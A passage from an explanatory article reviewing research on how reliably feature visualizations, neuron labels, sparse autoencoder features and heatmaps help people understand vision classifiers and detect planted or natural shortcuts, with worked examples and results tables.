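The researchers did this to every unit in the last layer of Inception-V1, an image classifier, and could replace a unit's picture with another unit's or with the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent, because the detector was right 99.5 percent of the time. A second method needs no detector. Synthetic images usually excite a unit far more than any photograph does, so this method adds units that stay inactive at the levels photographs produce. With this method, all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 produced nearly the same picture, and accuracy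 did not change.

Both tricks require access to the network's weights, so they mainly matter to an outside auditor who has reason to distrust the developer. But Geirhos and colleagues also tested an ordinary Inception-V1. They generated a picture for each class and compared the activity it caused in every layer with the activity that photographs caused. A score of 1 means that a synthetic "cat" resembles cat photographs as closely as they resemble each other, and a score of 0 means that it resembles them no more than photographs of other classes do. The score stayed near 0 for about the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third.

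Some difference is expected in early layers, which respond to colors and simple textures. The low scores continued into layers that supposedly detect parts of objects, where they are harder to explain. The test covered only pictures for the final layer of one network, so visualizations of units in middle layers might do better.

Their third argument is mathematical. Suppose someone knows which images produce a unit's highest and lowest responses, and the values of those responses, and wants to predict the response to a new image. Guessing the midpoint is never wrong by more than (f_max − f_min)/2. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for neural networks in general, no way of using the two images can guarantee a smaller error, or even correctly predict in every case whether the response will be closer to the maximum or the minimum. This is because for any such function there is another with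 the same extremes that behaves differently in between. For example, a neuron that detects dogs and one that detects curls could both respond most strongly to the same image of a poodle but respond differently to sheep.

The same reasoning applies to top-activating photographs, since they are extremes too. But the proof concerns guarantees, which must hold even in the worst case, and trained networks may not be the worst case. Experiments are needed to find out whether the pictures help people in practice.

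### How well people predict a unit's response

Someone who understands what excites a unit should be able to predict how covering part of an image will change the unit's response. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They made two copies of photographs that strongly excite a unit in Inception-V1. A square covered the area that mattered most to the response in one copy and the area that mattered least in the other. Participants chose the copy they thought would excite the unit more, usually with nine reference images as a guide.

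People answered correctly 68 percent of the time with synthetic images as references, and 66 to 67 percent of the time with photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except in one important patch. They were correct 60 percent of the time with no references, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The synthetic images therefore added about 8 percentage points to what people could work out from the photograph alone, and had no clear advantage over the simpler references. This is evidence against the claim that synthetic images are especially good at isolating causes.

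Larger and more accurate networks were not easier to read. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel compared nine networks with 6.8 to 89 million weights, trained on up to 400 million images. Participants saw images that excite a unit and images that do not, then picked which of two new photographs would excite it more. They gave more than 130,000 answers about 767 units. With photographs as references, they were right about 80 percent of the time for every network. Synthetic images helped less for every network, and no network was easier to interpret than the almost ten-year-old Inception-V1.

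These scores came from the easiest version of the task, in which the two new photographs were the ones in the dataset that excited the neuron most and least. Accuracy dropped sharply when Zimmermann and colleagues took the photographs from the 99th percentile of responses instead. With synthetic references, it fell close to chance when they made the task harder. In the invented example, the image at the 99th percentile would rank 500th of 50,000, well past the point where dogs start to become less common.

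People reached even the 80 percent partly by elimination. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the task but replaced the exciting reference images with ones from the middle of the ranking, which contain almost no information about the unit. People should have been guessing, but they were still right 60 percent of the time for a ResNet-50 and 54 percent for a vision transformer, probably because the unexciting references showed them what the unit ignores. The ResNet-50 scored slightly higher than the vision transformer in the original study, 83 percent to 80, but the order reverses when the scores are measured from these new baselines.

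### The same neuron on different datasets

The choice of dataset can also change the label. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) reports this for a language model, using sentences instead of images. Within each dataset, the sentences that most excited neuron 221 were consistent enough to suggest a label, but the labels were unrelated. In a set of Quora questions, the top sentences were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they described historical events and began with dates. In novels, they showed characters taking something out of a pocket or a briefcase.

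To find out how common this is, the researchers looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how the sentences had been chosen. The table shows how often both annotators found a pattern.

| Where the ten sentences came from | Sets with a pattern |
|---|---|
| Top sentences for one of 25 neurons | 80% |
| Top sentences for one of 33 random directions | 82% |
| Random sentences | 14% |

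Random directions, which are arbitrary weighted mixtures of all the neurons in a layer, produced convincing patterns as often as single neurons did. A convincing pattern is therefore weak evidence that the network uses a particular neuron to represent anything. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the study's four datasets.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to how the model arranges sentences. It places similar sentences close together, so the sentences farthest in any direction tend to resemble each other. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the farthest sentences differ between datasets. Annotators contributed too, since some found almost three times as many patterns per set of sentences as others.

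Image networks also place similar pictures close together, so the same thing could happen in them, although this experiment does not show how often. *Feature Visualization* reports that random directions in an image network often look meaningful, but less often than single neurons do. An engineer can check a label by repeating the search on a different dataset. On a dataset of furniture, for example, the curl neuron's top images would all be rugs.

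### Checking a label on more images

The simplest check is to look beyond the top images by sorting all the images by response, dividing them into bands and drawing some at random from each. In the invented example, 20 images from ranks 101 to 1,000 would include only four or five dogs, which would show that the neuron responds to other things. The engineer should also draw 20 random photographs of dogs and see how many activate the neuron. In the example, only about one would. As with snow, the person judging the images should not know how strongly the neuron responded to them.

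A more exact check is to score the label by how well it predicts the neuron's responses to images not used to choose the label. A person or a model marks which images fit the label, and the engineer compares these marks with the neuron's responses. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 ways to compute this score.

They reasoned that a correct label should score higher than one that is too narrow or too broad. The Missing Labels test randomly removes half of the marks from a correct label, and the Extra Labels test doubles the number of marks by adding random images. A score fails unless it drops noticeably in both tests. The table applies the tests to the curl neuron, assuming that the 1,000 images that activate it are exactly the ones that show tight curls. The last column gives the scores for "dog".

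| Score | "Tight curls" | Half the marks missing | Twice as many marks | "Dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall: share of activating images that fit the label | 100% | 50% | 100% | 30% |
| Precision: share of fitting images that activate the neuron | 100% | 100% | 50% | 6% |
| Accuracy | 100% | 99% | 98% | 89% |
| AUC | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| F1 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| Intersection over union (IoU) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
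| Correlation | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

Recall can't distinguish the right label from one that is far too broad, and precision can't detect one that is too narrow. (Some researchers use these two names the other way around.) Accuracy is high for every label, even "dog", because most images neither fit the label nor activate the neuron. For neurons that respond more rarely, accuracy and AUC change even less. F1 and IoU combine both kinds of error:

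F1 = 2 × both / (active + fitting) = 600/6,000 = 0.10

IoU = both / (active + fitting − both) = 300/5,700 = 0.05

Here "both" is the number of images that fit the label "dog" and also activate the neuron.

Oikarinen and colleagues applied both tests to real neurons in image and language networks and to simulated neurons. Only five scores passed in both settings: F1, IoU, correlation, cosine similarity, and the area under the precision-recall curve. Recall, precision, accuracy, AUC, and the difference in average response between images that fit the label and other images all failed at least one test. The most common check in the literature, showing people the top images and asking whether the label fits, measures only recall. On that check, the label "dog" would score 100 percent on the top 100 images.

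Correlation also fails if researchers compute it on a mixture of top images and random ones, which many do to save effort. Suppose the engineer takes 25 of the top 100 images and 25 random images. All 25 top images show dogs, but only two or three of the random ones do. The correlation between "dog" and activity is about 0.9 in this sample, although it is 0.1 on the full dataset, because the sample includes almost none of the 700 activating images without dogs.

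Passing is a minimum requirement. Cosine similarity passed, for example, but it depends heavily on a neuron's average response. In a second comparison, Oikarinen and colleagues used neurons whose meaning they already knew, such as those in the last layer, and checked whether each score ranked correct labels above wrong ones. Correlation on the full dataset did best, at 0.88 out of 1, followed by recall at 0.67 and correlation on top and random images at 0.66.

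### Features from sparse autoencoders

A neuron that responds to cats, foxes and cars has no good label, however carefully one tests it. Many researchers now label the features of a sparse autoencoder instead. This is a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activity a as a sum of a few items from a long list:

a ≈ b + Σ z_k d_k

Here b is a constant, each d_k is a fixed direction, and z_k is the strength of feature k, which is zero for most features on any given image. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one thing, but they usually find out what it stands for by looking at its top images, so the earlier problems return.

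Colin and colleagues tested such features in six vision transformers, using 13,400 answers from 377 people. Participants saw a synthetic image and nine photographs that strongly excited the feature, with heatmaps, then clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new photograph. On a scale where chance is 50, they scored 86 for a network trained on ordinary class labels and between 71 and 80 for four general-purpose networks trained in other ways. Features that responded to a small, definite area were easier to locate.

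Participants also described features in words and rated their confidence. They were most confident about DINOv2, one of the general-purpose networks, although it had the lowest clicking score and their descriptions of its features agreed least. Their confidence was therefore a poor guide to whether they had understood a feature.

Automatic measures can be just as misleading. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) uses the Monosemanticity Score as its main measure, which rates a feature by how similar its top images are to each other. The curl neuron would score well, since its top images are all poodles. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) compared this score with several others across 27 combinations of autoencoder, network and dataset. Most pairs of measures were at best moderately correlated, and the Monosemanticity Score did not correlate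 strongly with any of the others.

They also scored labels by prediction. A language model read descriptions of patches from five top images, proposed a label, and used it to predict the feature's response to patches of ten other images. The predictions' average correlation with the real responses was at most 0.43. This score correlated moderately with people's performance on the same task (r = 0.62), but the comparison used only 14 images, so the true correlation could be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87. Half of the ten images were top images and half were random, a design that Oikarinen and colleagues warn against, so broad labels may have scored too high.

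Some interpretability measures don't reliably distinguish trained autoencoders from ones that have learned little or nothing. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed parts of their autoencoders at random values and got an interpretability score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 after full training. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) found that existing measures for vision models did not reliably separate trained autoencoders from untrained ones.

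Klotz and colleagues propose two measures of how well an autoencoder's features match visual attributes. The first finds the group of features that best matches an attribute people have marked in a set of images. The second uses pairs of synthetic images that differ in one attribute, such as a bird with a plain belly and the same bird with a striped one, and checks whether the matching features switch on or off with the attribute. Autoencoders with more features did better on the first test but often worse on the second, because a larger set is more likely to include features that happen to occur with stripes but don't respond to them.

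Another approach tests how a feature affects the network's output. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) notes that the images that most activate a feature provide only correlational evidence. Its method gives a vision-language model a blank white image, turns up one feature and has the model describe the image. If the description mentions snow, the feature can make the model report snow when there is none. This is evidence about the feature's effects, but the images that normally activate it might still share something else, such as large white areas.

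## Do explanations help people predict errors and find faults?

Heatmaps, top-activating images and feature visualizations can all mislead, but they might still help more often than they hurt. To find out, researchers compare people who see explanations with people who don't. If an explanation gives someone an understanding of a classifier, it should make them better at predicting the classifier's answers:

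gain = P(correct prediction | explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation)

A prediction counts as correct if it matches the classifier's output, even when that output is wrong. If the classifier labels a husky as a wolf, the correct prediction is "wolf". In other studies, people try to find a fault that researchers deliberately planted in a classifier.

### Huskies and wolves

The example of huskies in the snow comes from an experiment by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016). Their paper, *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, a method that alters a photograph region by region, records how the classifier's output changes, and fits a simple linear formula that gives each region a weight. They trained a classifier on a biased set of photographs, and it learned to tell wolves from huskies by the background. They asked people whether they trusted the classifier before and after seeing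 LIME's explanations, and the explanations helped people notice that it relied on the background.

But people can lose trust in a classifier without understanding it. The same people answered both times, so some may have become suspicious just because they were asked again. Nobody saw a meaningless heatmap for comparison.

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with a stricter test. In each of three rounds, participants studied five photographs along with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new ones. Some also saw heatmaps while studying, but nobody saw them during the test, because a heatmap can give away the answer. Half of the classifier's answers were wrong, so someone who just named the animal would do no better than chance.

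The researchers also used two other tasks. In one, the classifier distinguished two families of leaves that most people can't tell apart. In the other, it distinguished kit foxes from red foxes in ImageNet, again with half of its answers wrong. A control group saw maps that were made without the classifier and showed whatever was conspicuous in each photograph. The table shows the average share of correct predictions over the three rounds.

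| What people saw while studying | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No heatmap | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Map made without the classifier | 59% | 77% | 56% |
| Gradient | 66% | 85% | 60% |
| Gradient times input | 66% | 80% | 57% |
| Integrated Gradients | 71% | 83% | 59% |
| SmoothGrad (average gradient over noisy copies) | 74% | 85% | 56% |
| Occlusion (change in output when a patch is covered) | 75% | 83% | 55% |
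| Grad-CAM | 82% | 83% | 54% |

Each figure comes from about 30 people who made 21 predictions each, so differences of a few points could be chance. Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad helped significantly with the huskies and wolves, as did the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients with the leaves. No method helped with the foxes, and Grad-CAM, the best method for the huskies, had the lowest score there. The maps generated without the classifier made little difference on the first two tasks, so the gains there probably didn't come just from people paying more attention to pictures with an overlay.

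Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps show which part of an image a classifier uses, but not which features of that part matter. Learning that the background matters is nearly enough to predict the husky classifier's answers, because snow is easy to tell from grass. But if a heatmap marks the ears of both foxes, people still don't know whether the classifier responds to their length, shape or color. To test this idea, the researchers used a computer measure of how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked in each task. The more alike the regions looked, the less the heatmaps helped. With only three tasks, however, some other difference could explain this result.

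More faithful heatmaps did not help people more. A common way to measure faithfulness is to remove the pixels the heatmap ranks as most important first and see how quickly the classifier's score falls. On the two tasks where heatmaps helped, some of the methods that did best on this measure helped people least.

Photographs may also be poor material for such tests. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) points out that people have strong intuitions about images, which can make up for a bad explanation. The group without heatmaps shows how well people do on intuition alone, but intuition may also help people who see a heatmap ignore its misleading parts. An equally misleading heatmap might do more harm with unfamiliar kinds of data.

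### Guessing the wrong label

Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, used only images that an algorithm had misclassified, whereas the fox task also had people predict correct answers. They showed online workers an ImageNet photograph with its correct label, told them that the algorithm had misclassified it, and asked them to pick the algorithm's answer from five options.

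Some workers also saw five heatmaps. Three blacked out all but the most important 20, 40 or 50 percent of the picture, and the other two came from Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad.

In the first experiment, workers were right 81 percent of the time without heatmaps and 73 percent with them. The two conditions used different photographs, though, and the set without heatmaps contained more mistakes between similar-looking objects, which were the easiest to guess. To correct for this, one can apply the accuracies without heatmaps to the mix of mistakes in the other set:

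0.29 × 0.76 + 0.23 × 0.77 + 0.28 × 0.87 + 0.15 × 0.75 + 0.05 × 0.78 = 0.79

The different mix therefore accounts for about 2 of the 8 points. In the second experiment, Shen and Huang used the same 200 photographs in both conditions, with a separate group of workers for each. Accuracy fell again, from 73 to 63 percent.

| Type of mistake | First experiment: no heatmaps | First experiment: heatmaps | Second experiment: no heatmaps | Second experiment: heatmaps |
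|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier used only part of the object | 76% | 77% | 52% | 57% |
| Classifier named another object in the picture | 77% | 83% | 71% | 74% |
| Similar-looking object | 87% | 71% | 84% | 66% |
| Misleading context | 75% | 54% | 59% | 41% |
| Wrong label in the dataset | 78% | 71% | 77% | 67% |
| All | 81% | 73% | 73% | 63% |

The losses were statistically significant only for similar-looking objects and misleading context. Photographs of similar-looking objects made up 112 of the 200 in the second experiment and accounted for most of the overall loss. The small gains in the first two rows could be due to chance.

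The answer options probably contributed to this result. The four wrong ones were random labels from ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the right answer often stands out even to someone who knows nothing about the classifier. Dujmović and colleagues raised the same objection to earlier guessing experiments. A heatmap can add little when the choice is this easy, but it can draw attention to a detail that happens to resemble one of the wrong options. A harder version could use the classifier's next-highest-scoring labels as the wrong options.

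The results for misleading context are more worrying, because heatmaps worked well for this kind of mistake in the husky studies. In one example, the classifier had labeled a photograph of a bathroom "shower curtain", although there was no curtain. Highlighting the bathroom should have helped people guess this label. However, the second experiment had only 18 such photographs, and Shen and Huang had sorted the mistakes by eye, so context may not have caused all 18.

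Shen and Huang's experiments show that adding a set of five heatmaps made people worse at this task. Because people saw all five at once, it is impossible to tell which maps were responsible. A useful map may have got lost among the other four, or the maps may have seemed to contradict each other. Shen and Huang acknowledge this. A single well-chosen map might not have made people worse.

### Judging whether a prediction is right

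A doctor or a birdwatcher who uses a classifier often doesn't know the correct answer. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations help such users recognize the classifier's mistakes. They ran 19 studies with 50 participants each, mostly using photographs of birds from 200 species. They hid the species names so that people had to rely on the explanations.

In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. With Grad-CAM heatmaps, they accepted 72.4 percent of the correct predictions and 67.2 percent of the wrong ones. With the three other kinds of explanation, they accepted between 54 and 63 percent of the wrong predictions.

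In a second task, participants saw four heatmaps of the same photograph, each for a different species, and had to pick the correct species. They succeeded for 71.2 percent of the birds that the classifier had identified correctly, but for only 26.4 percent of those it had misidentified, where guessing would give 25 percent. When asked to pick the classifier's answer instead, they were right for 53.6 percent of the misidentified birds. The heatmaps therefore gave people some idea of what the classifier had answered, but barely helped them tell when it was wrong. Even a perfectly faithful heatmap might do no better, since it reflects the same computation that produced the mistake.

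Kim and colleagues describe the tendency to accept wrong predictions as confirmation bias, but they did not vary what participants believed beforehand. Every group also saw explanations, because with the names hidden, people without explanations would have had no basis for judging the predictions. The study therefore can't show that the heatmaps made people more trusting.

The average of the two acceptance rates, 70 percent, measures how readily people agreed, and the 5-point gap between them measures how well people could tell right predictions from wrong ones. People may agree readily because they assume that classifiers are usually right, which is often reasonable, or because they tend to say yes when unsure, so "overtrust" would be a safer name than "confirmation bias". To test for confirmation bias, researchers could tell half of the participants that the classifier is usually right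 and the other half that it is usually wrong, then check whether the two groups judge the same heatmaps differently.

People valued the explanations even though they made poor use of them. On average, participants would choose a classifier without explanations over one with them only if it was at least 6.2 percentage points more accurate in low-risk uses, or 10.9 points in high-risk ones. They rated their understanding at 3.8 out of 5 after the task, and at 3.5 after learning their scores. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, also warn that people in user studies tend to overestimate how well they understand a model. Asking engineers whether they found a heatmap helpful is therefore a poor substitute for testing how well they perform with it.

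### Planting a fault

In the husky experiment, the shortcut was visible in the photographs people saw. An engineer checking a new classifier may not have a photograph that contains the shortcut, or may not think to look for it. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) studied this situation by planting shortcuts.

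The researchers trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognize ten dog breeds. To plant a shortcut, they added a small text tag or vertical stripes to the training images of one class, or blurred the backgrounds of those images. For example, they pasted a hospital's tag, "MGH", onto the hand X-rays of children in the pre-puberty class.

They then checked that each network had learned the shortcut. For a signal s that goes with class j, the spurious score is

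score = P(f(x + s) = j | f(x) ≠ j)

Here f(x) is the network's answer for an image x without the signal, and x + s is the same image with the signal added. The score is the fraction of images not originally classified as j that the network classifies as j once the signal is added. The researchers called a network faulty if its score was above 0.85 for one of the signals, and normal if its score was below 0.1 for all three signals and every class.

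They tested four heatmap methods: the gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation. They compared pairs of heatmaps using structural similarity, which is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The table gives the range across the four methods for the hand X-rays.

| Measure | Heatmaps compared | A useful method scores | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
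| Known signal | Faulty network's map of an image with the signal, and an ideal map that marks only the signal | High | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Cause for concern | Faulty and normal networks' maps of an image without the signal | Low | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| False alarm | Faulty and normal networks' maps of an image with the signal | Low | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

When the image contained the tag, all four methods marked it fairly well. None marked the blurred background clearly, although the networks relied on it just as heavily. The false alarm scores show that normal networks produced heatmaps of tagged images rather similar to those from networks that relied on the tag, much as in the watermark experiment with cats and dogs. Guided Backpropagation was best at marking the known tag but also had the highest false alarm score.

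The second row is harder to interpret. Three of the four methods scored 0.35 to 0.39 for the tag, which is weak similarity by Adebayo and colleagues' own rule of thumb (0.2 to 0.4), so the two networks' maps did look different. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that heatmaps of images without the signal don't warn the engineer. Noisy maps tend to differ anyway, so we can't tell whether this difference is a warning without also knowing how similar the maps of two normal networks are. In any case, an engineer with one network to check has no normal version to compare it with.

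The researchers also tested two other kinds of explanation. TCAV, a concept method, starts with images that the user has collected to show a concept, such as hospital tags. It finds the direction v in the network's internal activity that separates these images from others, and then measures how strongly a small step in that direction raises the score for a class:

sensitivity = ∇S(a) · v

where a is the activity of one layer and S is the class score. TCAV revealed the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but struggled with the blur. It produced fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. Its scores for ordinary concepts, such as the wrist, gave no hint that anything else was wrong, so it works only for someone who already suspects the tag.

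Influence functions, the other kind, rank the training images by how much each affects the network's result on a test image. If the test image has a tag and the top-ranked training images do too, the tag may be a shortcut. Again, the engineer has to choose a test image with a tag and notice what the top-ranked images have in common.

Finding the concepts automatically might avoid this problem. Adebayo and colleagues tried dividing the images into segments and treating each kind of segment as a possible concept. But the segmentation isolated the tag in only 25 percent of the examples and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

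### Finding the fault without a hint

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to judge the dog-breed networks. About half had trained a machine learning model before. Participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores, influential training images or only the network's predictions, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the network for use. In half of the conditions, participants were blinded (they did not know about possible shortcuts), and in the others they received an explicit hint. The table shows the median ratings.

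| Explanation | No hint: normal network | No hint: faulty network | Hint: normal network | Hint: faulty network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

TCAV was the only explanation that brought the faulty network's median rating below 3, the middle of the scale, and it did so only with a hint. The researchers conclude that none of the methods works when the shortcut is unknown, and that only TCAV works when it is known.

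The ratings suggest a somewhat milder conclusion. Without a hint, people who saw only predictions gave the faulty network a 4, while those who saw any of the explanations gave it a 3, and the differences were statistically significant. Among people who saw influential training images, the lower rating probably reflects general caution, because they also gave the normal network a 3. But people who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the normal network a point higher than the faulty one, so they seem to have noticed something wrong.

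With TCAV, the hint lowered the median ratings of both the normal and the faulty network by one point, so the gap between them stayed the same. The faulty network's rating did fall below the middle of the scale, so whether TCAV works only with a hint depends partly on which rating counts as rejection. Medians of whole-number ratings are too coarse to settle this. In the group that got the hint but saw only predictions, the faulty network even had a higher median than the normal one.

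A rating of 3 would not stop a hospital from using a faulty network. It might lead a careful engineer to keep looking, but with no indication of what to look for.

### Explanations that repeat the background

People can also miss a shortcut that an explanation shows openly. Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, studied explanations made up of example images. Suppose a classifier labels a person near a railway track as in danger, and the explanation shows five other photographs that the classifier supposedly treats similarly. If a person is close to the track in all five, the classifier seems to use distance, but if all five have the same background, it seems to use the background, which it shouldn't.

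Fifty-nine people rated, from 0 to 100, how well such a system had done its job. Each person saw 128 explanations, in which the five photographs either all matched the original in a given attribute or varied in that attribute.

| Attribute | Same in all five photographs | Varied |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the track | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction the person faces | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| What the person is doing | 57.4 | 51.2 |
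| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

People rightly preferred explanations that kept the first three attributes the same. They should also have preferred explanations in which the background varied, but their ratings hardly differed. Of the 59 people, 40 showed no clear preference, 14 preferred a constant background and only 5 preferred a varied one. When the distance varied, people even gave significantly higher ratings if the background stayed the same, so they rated a system more highly when it seemed to have learned the place instead of the danger.

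This happened even though an instruction video had warned them that explanations could be too similar to the original image, and that a system with such explanations might fail on other images. Müller and Klausing suggest that people may have replaced the question of what the system had learned with an easier one, and looked only at the attributes that matter for danger.

The study is limited because its participants were not experts in railways or AI, and the researchers simulated the system and its explanations. They also asked for an overall rating, so some participants may have noticed the repeated background but not thought it important enough to lower their rating. A direct question, such as "Does the system use the background?", might have produced better answers. But in real explanations the background would rarely repeat so exactly. An engineer would see different snowy fields, for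 instance, and would have to notice that all of them were snowy.

### Detecting and repairing shortcuts with many heatmaps

Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) computes a heatmap for every image and groups similar ones, so people don't have to inspect thousands of heatmaps one at a time. If a classifier recognizes some horses by their shape and others by a watermark, the two kinds of heatmap should form separate groups.

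Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested SpRAy under difficult conditions. Most of their datasets had 1,000 images and a strong planted shortcut, with only ten counterexamples in a group. In one, nearly all the smiling faces had a bold watermark and nearly all the others had a faint one. Ordinary validation accuracy would not have revealed these faults. A network trained to find cancer in tissue images was right 99 percent of the time on validation images with the same shortcut, but 55 percent on a balanced test set.

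SpRAy worked almost perfectly for simple artificial images in which background brightness was the shortcut. For the faces, it put 30 images into the group of people who were not smiling but had a bold watermark, but only 6 belonged there. It found no usable groups in a second version of the face dataset or when gender was the shortcut for recognizing blond hair.

Automatic grouping almost never gave usable results, so Delzer and Bender usually drew the groups by hand on a plot of the heatmaps, after trying many settings. They knew which shortcut they had planted, and they doubt that someone who didn't know could have found the same groups. A method that seems automatic may therefore depend on a person who knows what to look for.

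SpRAy also found patterns that nobody had planted. In the tissue images, it picked out a black bar covering part of a few images, all from the same class. In the hair images, it grouped the images by background color. These groups distracted from the planted shortcut, but they may have reflected real shortcuts too.

The quality of the groups matters because many repair methods depend on identifying which images contain the shortcut. RR-ClArC, for example, retrains a network to respond less to the direction in its internal activity that corresponds to the shortcut. CFKD instead edits an image until the network's prediction changes. A teacher then judges whether the true class has changed. If it hasn't, CFKD adds the image to the training data with its old label. The table shows accuracy averaged over the four combinations of class and shortcut. The first two datasets are the versions with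 the stronger shortcut. The third consists of microscope images of ovarian follicles, in which size is a natural shortcut for maturity.

| Dataset | Before repair | RR-ClArC, true groups | RR-ClArC, SpRAy groups | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial squares | 51.1% | 79.6% | 86.8% | 94.5% |
| Smiling faces | 51.3% | 68.7% | 57.0% | 79.6% |
| Follicles | 72.5% | 79.8% | 68.8% | 83.9% |

With SpRAy's groups, RR-ClArC helped much less on the faces than it did with the true groups, and it made the follicle network worse. On the squares it did better with SpRAy's groups, even though the two sets of groups were almost identical, so some of these differences are due to chance. The smallest groups had only two validation images each, which made it hard to choose the best version of a network.

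CFKD had the best average accuracy on six of the nine datasets, though it did not help with one version of the tissue images. It works without dividing the data into groups, but it needs a teacher who does not rely on the shortcut. Delzer and Bender used a second network, trained on balanced data, as the teacher instead of a human expert. Human teachers might make more mistakes, especially if they are as indifferent to backgrounds as the participants in the railway study.

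### What planted faults leave out

Planted faults let researchers score a diagnosis, but researchers can plant only faults they can imagine and produce. A tag or a stripe is in one place and is easy to name, but information about a patient's race is spread over a whole X-ray at many levels of detail, and nobody knows how to add it to an image. Of the planted faults, the blur most resembles such a pattern, and the heatmaps did worst on it.

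Planted shortcuts are also unusually strong. A network with a spurious score above 0.85 changes its answer nearly every time the signal appears, while an ordinary classifier may combine a weak shortcut with good evidence. In three well-known networks, *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) found many explanations that combined relevant and irrelevant concepts. For one network, the irrelevant concepts may have come from the tool that translates the network's activity into concepts, not from the network. Researchers can rule out this kind of error with a planted fault because they know what the network learned.

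The normal networks in these studies are normal only with respect to the planted signals. They may have learned other shortcuts by accident, like the black bar in the tissue images. Someone who distrusts such a network may therefore be right, but the study counts their distrust as a false alarm.

Researchers also decide how many of the networks are faulty. Suppose an inspection flags 80 percent of faulty networks and 40 percent of normal ones (the numbers are invented). If half of all networks are faulty, as in many experiments, two thirds of the flagged ones really have a fault:

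0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.67

If only one network in ten is faulty, the share falls to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.36), or 18 percent. Engineers relying on an inspection that looks useful in an experiment could then mostly be searching for faults that don't exist.

Natural shortcuts avoid some of these problems, but researchers rarely have a complete list of them. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* tests its method on seven ImageNet classes in which earlier work had found shortcuts. The method consistently found the known shortcut among the three most important chains of features for the class, and switching off that feature made the network rely less on the shortcut, with little loss of accuracy. This shows that the method can find known shortcuts, but these may be easier to find than others.

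*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) describes a search that, without human inspection, flags features that a network relies on for a class but that rarely appear with that class in unbiased images. The search has found examples for "freight car" and "hummingbird", but it is difficult to know what unbiased images look like. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still considers detecting such shortcuts a significant challenge, and notes that sparse autoencoders often find nothing when the data differs from the training data.

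A team that relies on visual inspection can test the method by planting the kind of fault it worries about. The engineer with the huskies might train several copies of the classifier, some of them on wolf images with a faint compression trace added, and give all the copies to a colleague who doesn't know what the fault is or how many copies have it. The colleague inspects each copy as usual and writes down a diagnosis. If the colleague names the trace in few of the faulty copies, or reports equally convincing faults in the others, the team has little reason to trust the same inspection on its real classifier.

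## Testing a suspected cause by changing the image

A team can use planted faults to measure how reliable its inspections are in general, but not to find out whether snow causes its own classifier's mistakes. To test that, an engineer can change only the snow in a photograph and run the classifier again. This compares each dog with itself, so its distance from the camera and all other possible confounders stay the same, including those nobody thought to record.

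### The average effect of an attribute

The average effect of an attribute is the mean change in the output when only that attribute changes. Let f(x) be 1 if the classifier gets image x wrong and 0 if it gets it right. For n dogs, the average effect of snow compared with grass is

effect = (1/n) Σ [f(xᵢ on snow) − f(xᵢ on grass)]

Suppose the engineer makes two versions of 200 husky photographs, one on snow and one on grass, with these invented results.

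| | Correct on grass | Wrong on grass | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on snow | 150 | 6 | 156 |
| Wrong on snow | 24 | 20 | 44 |
| All | 174 | 26 | 200 |

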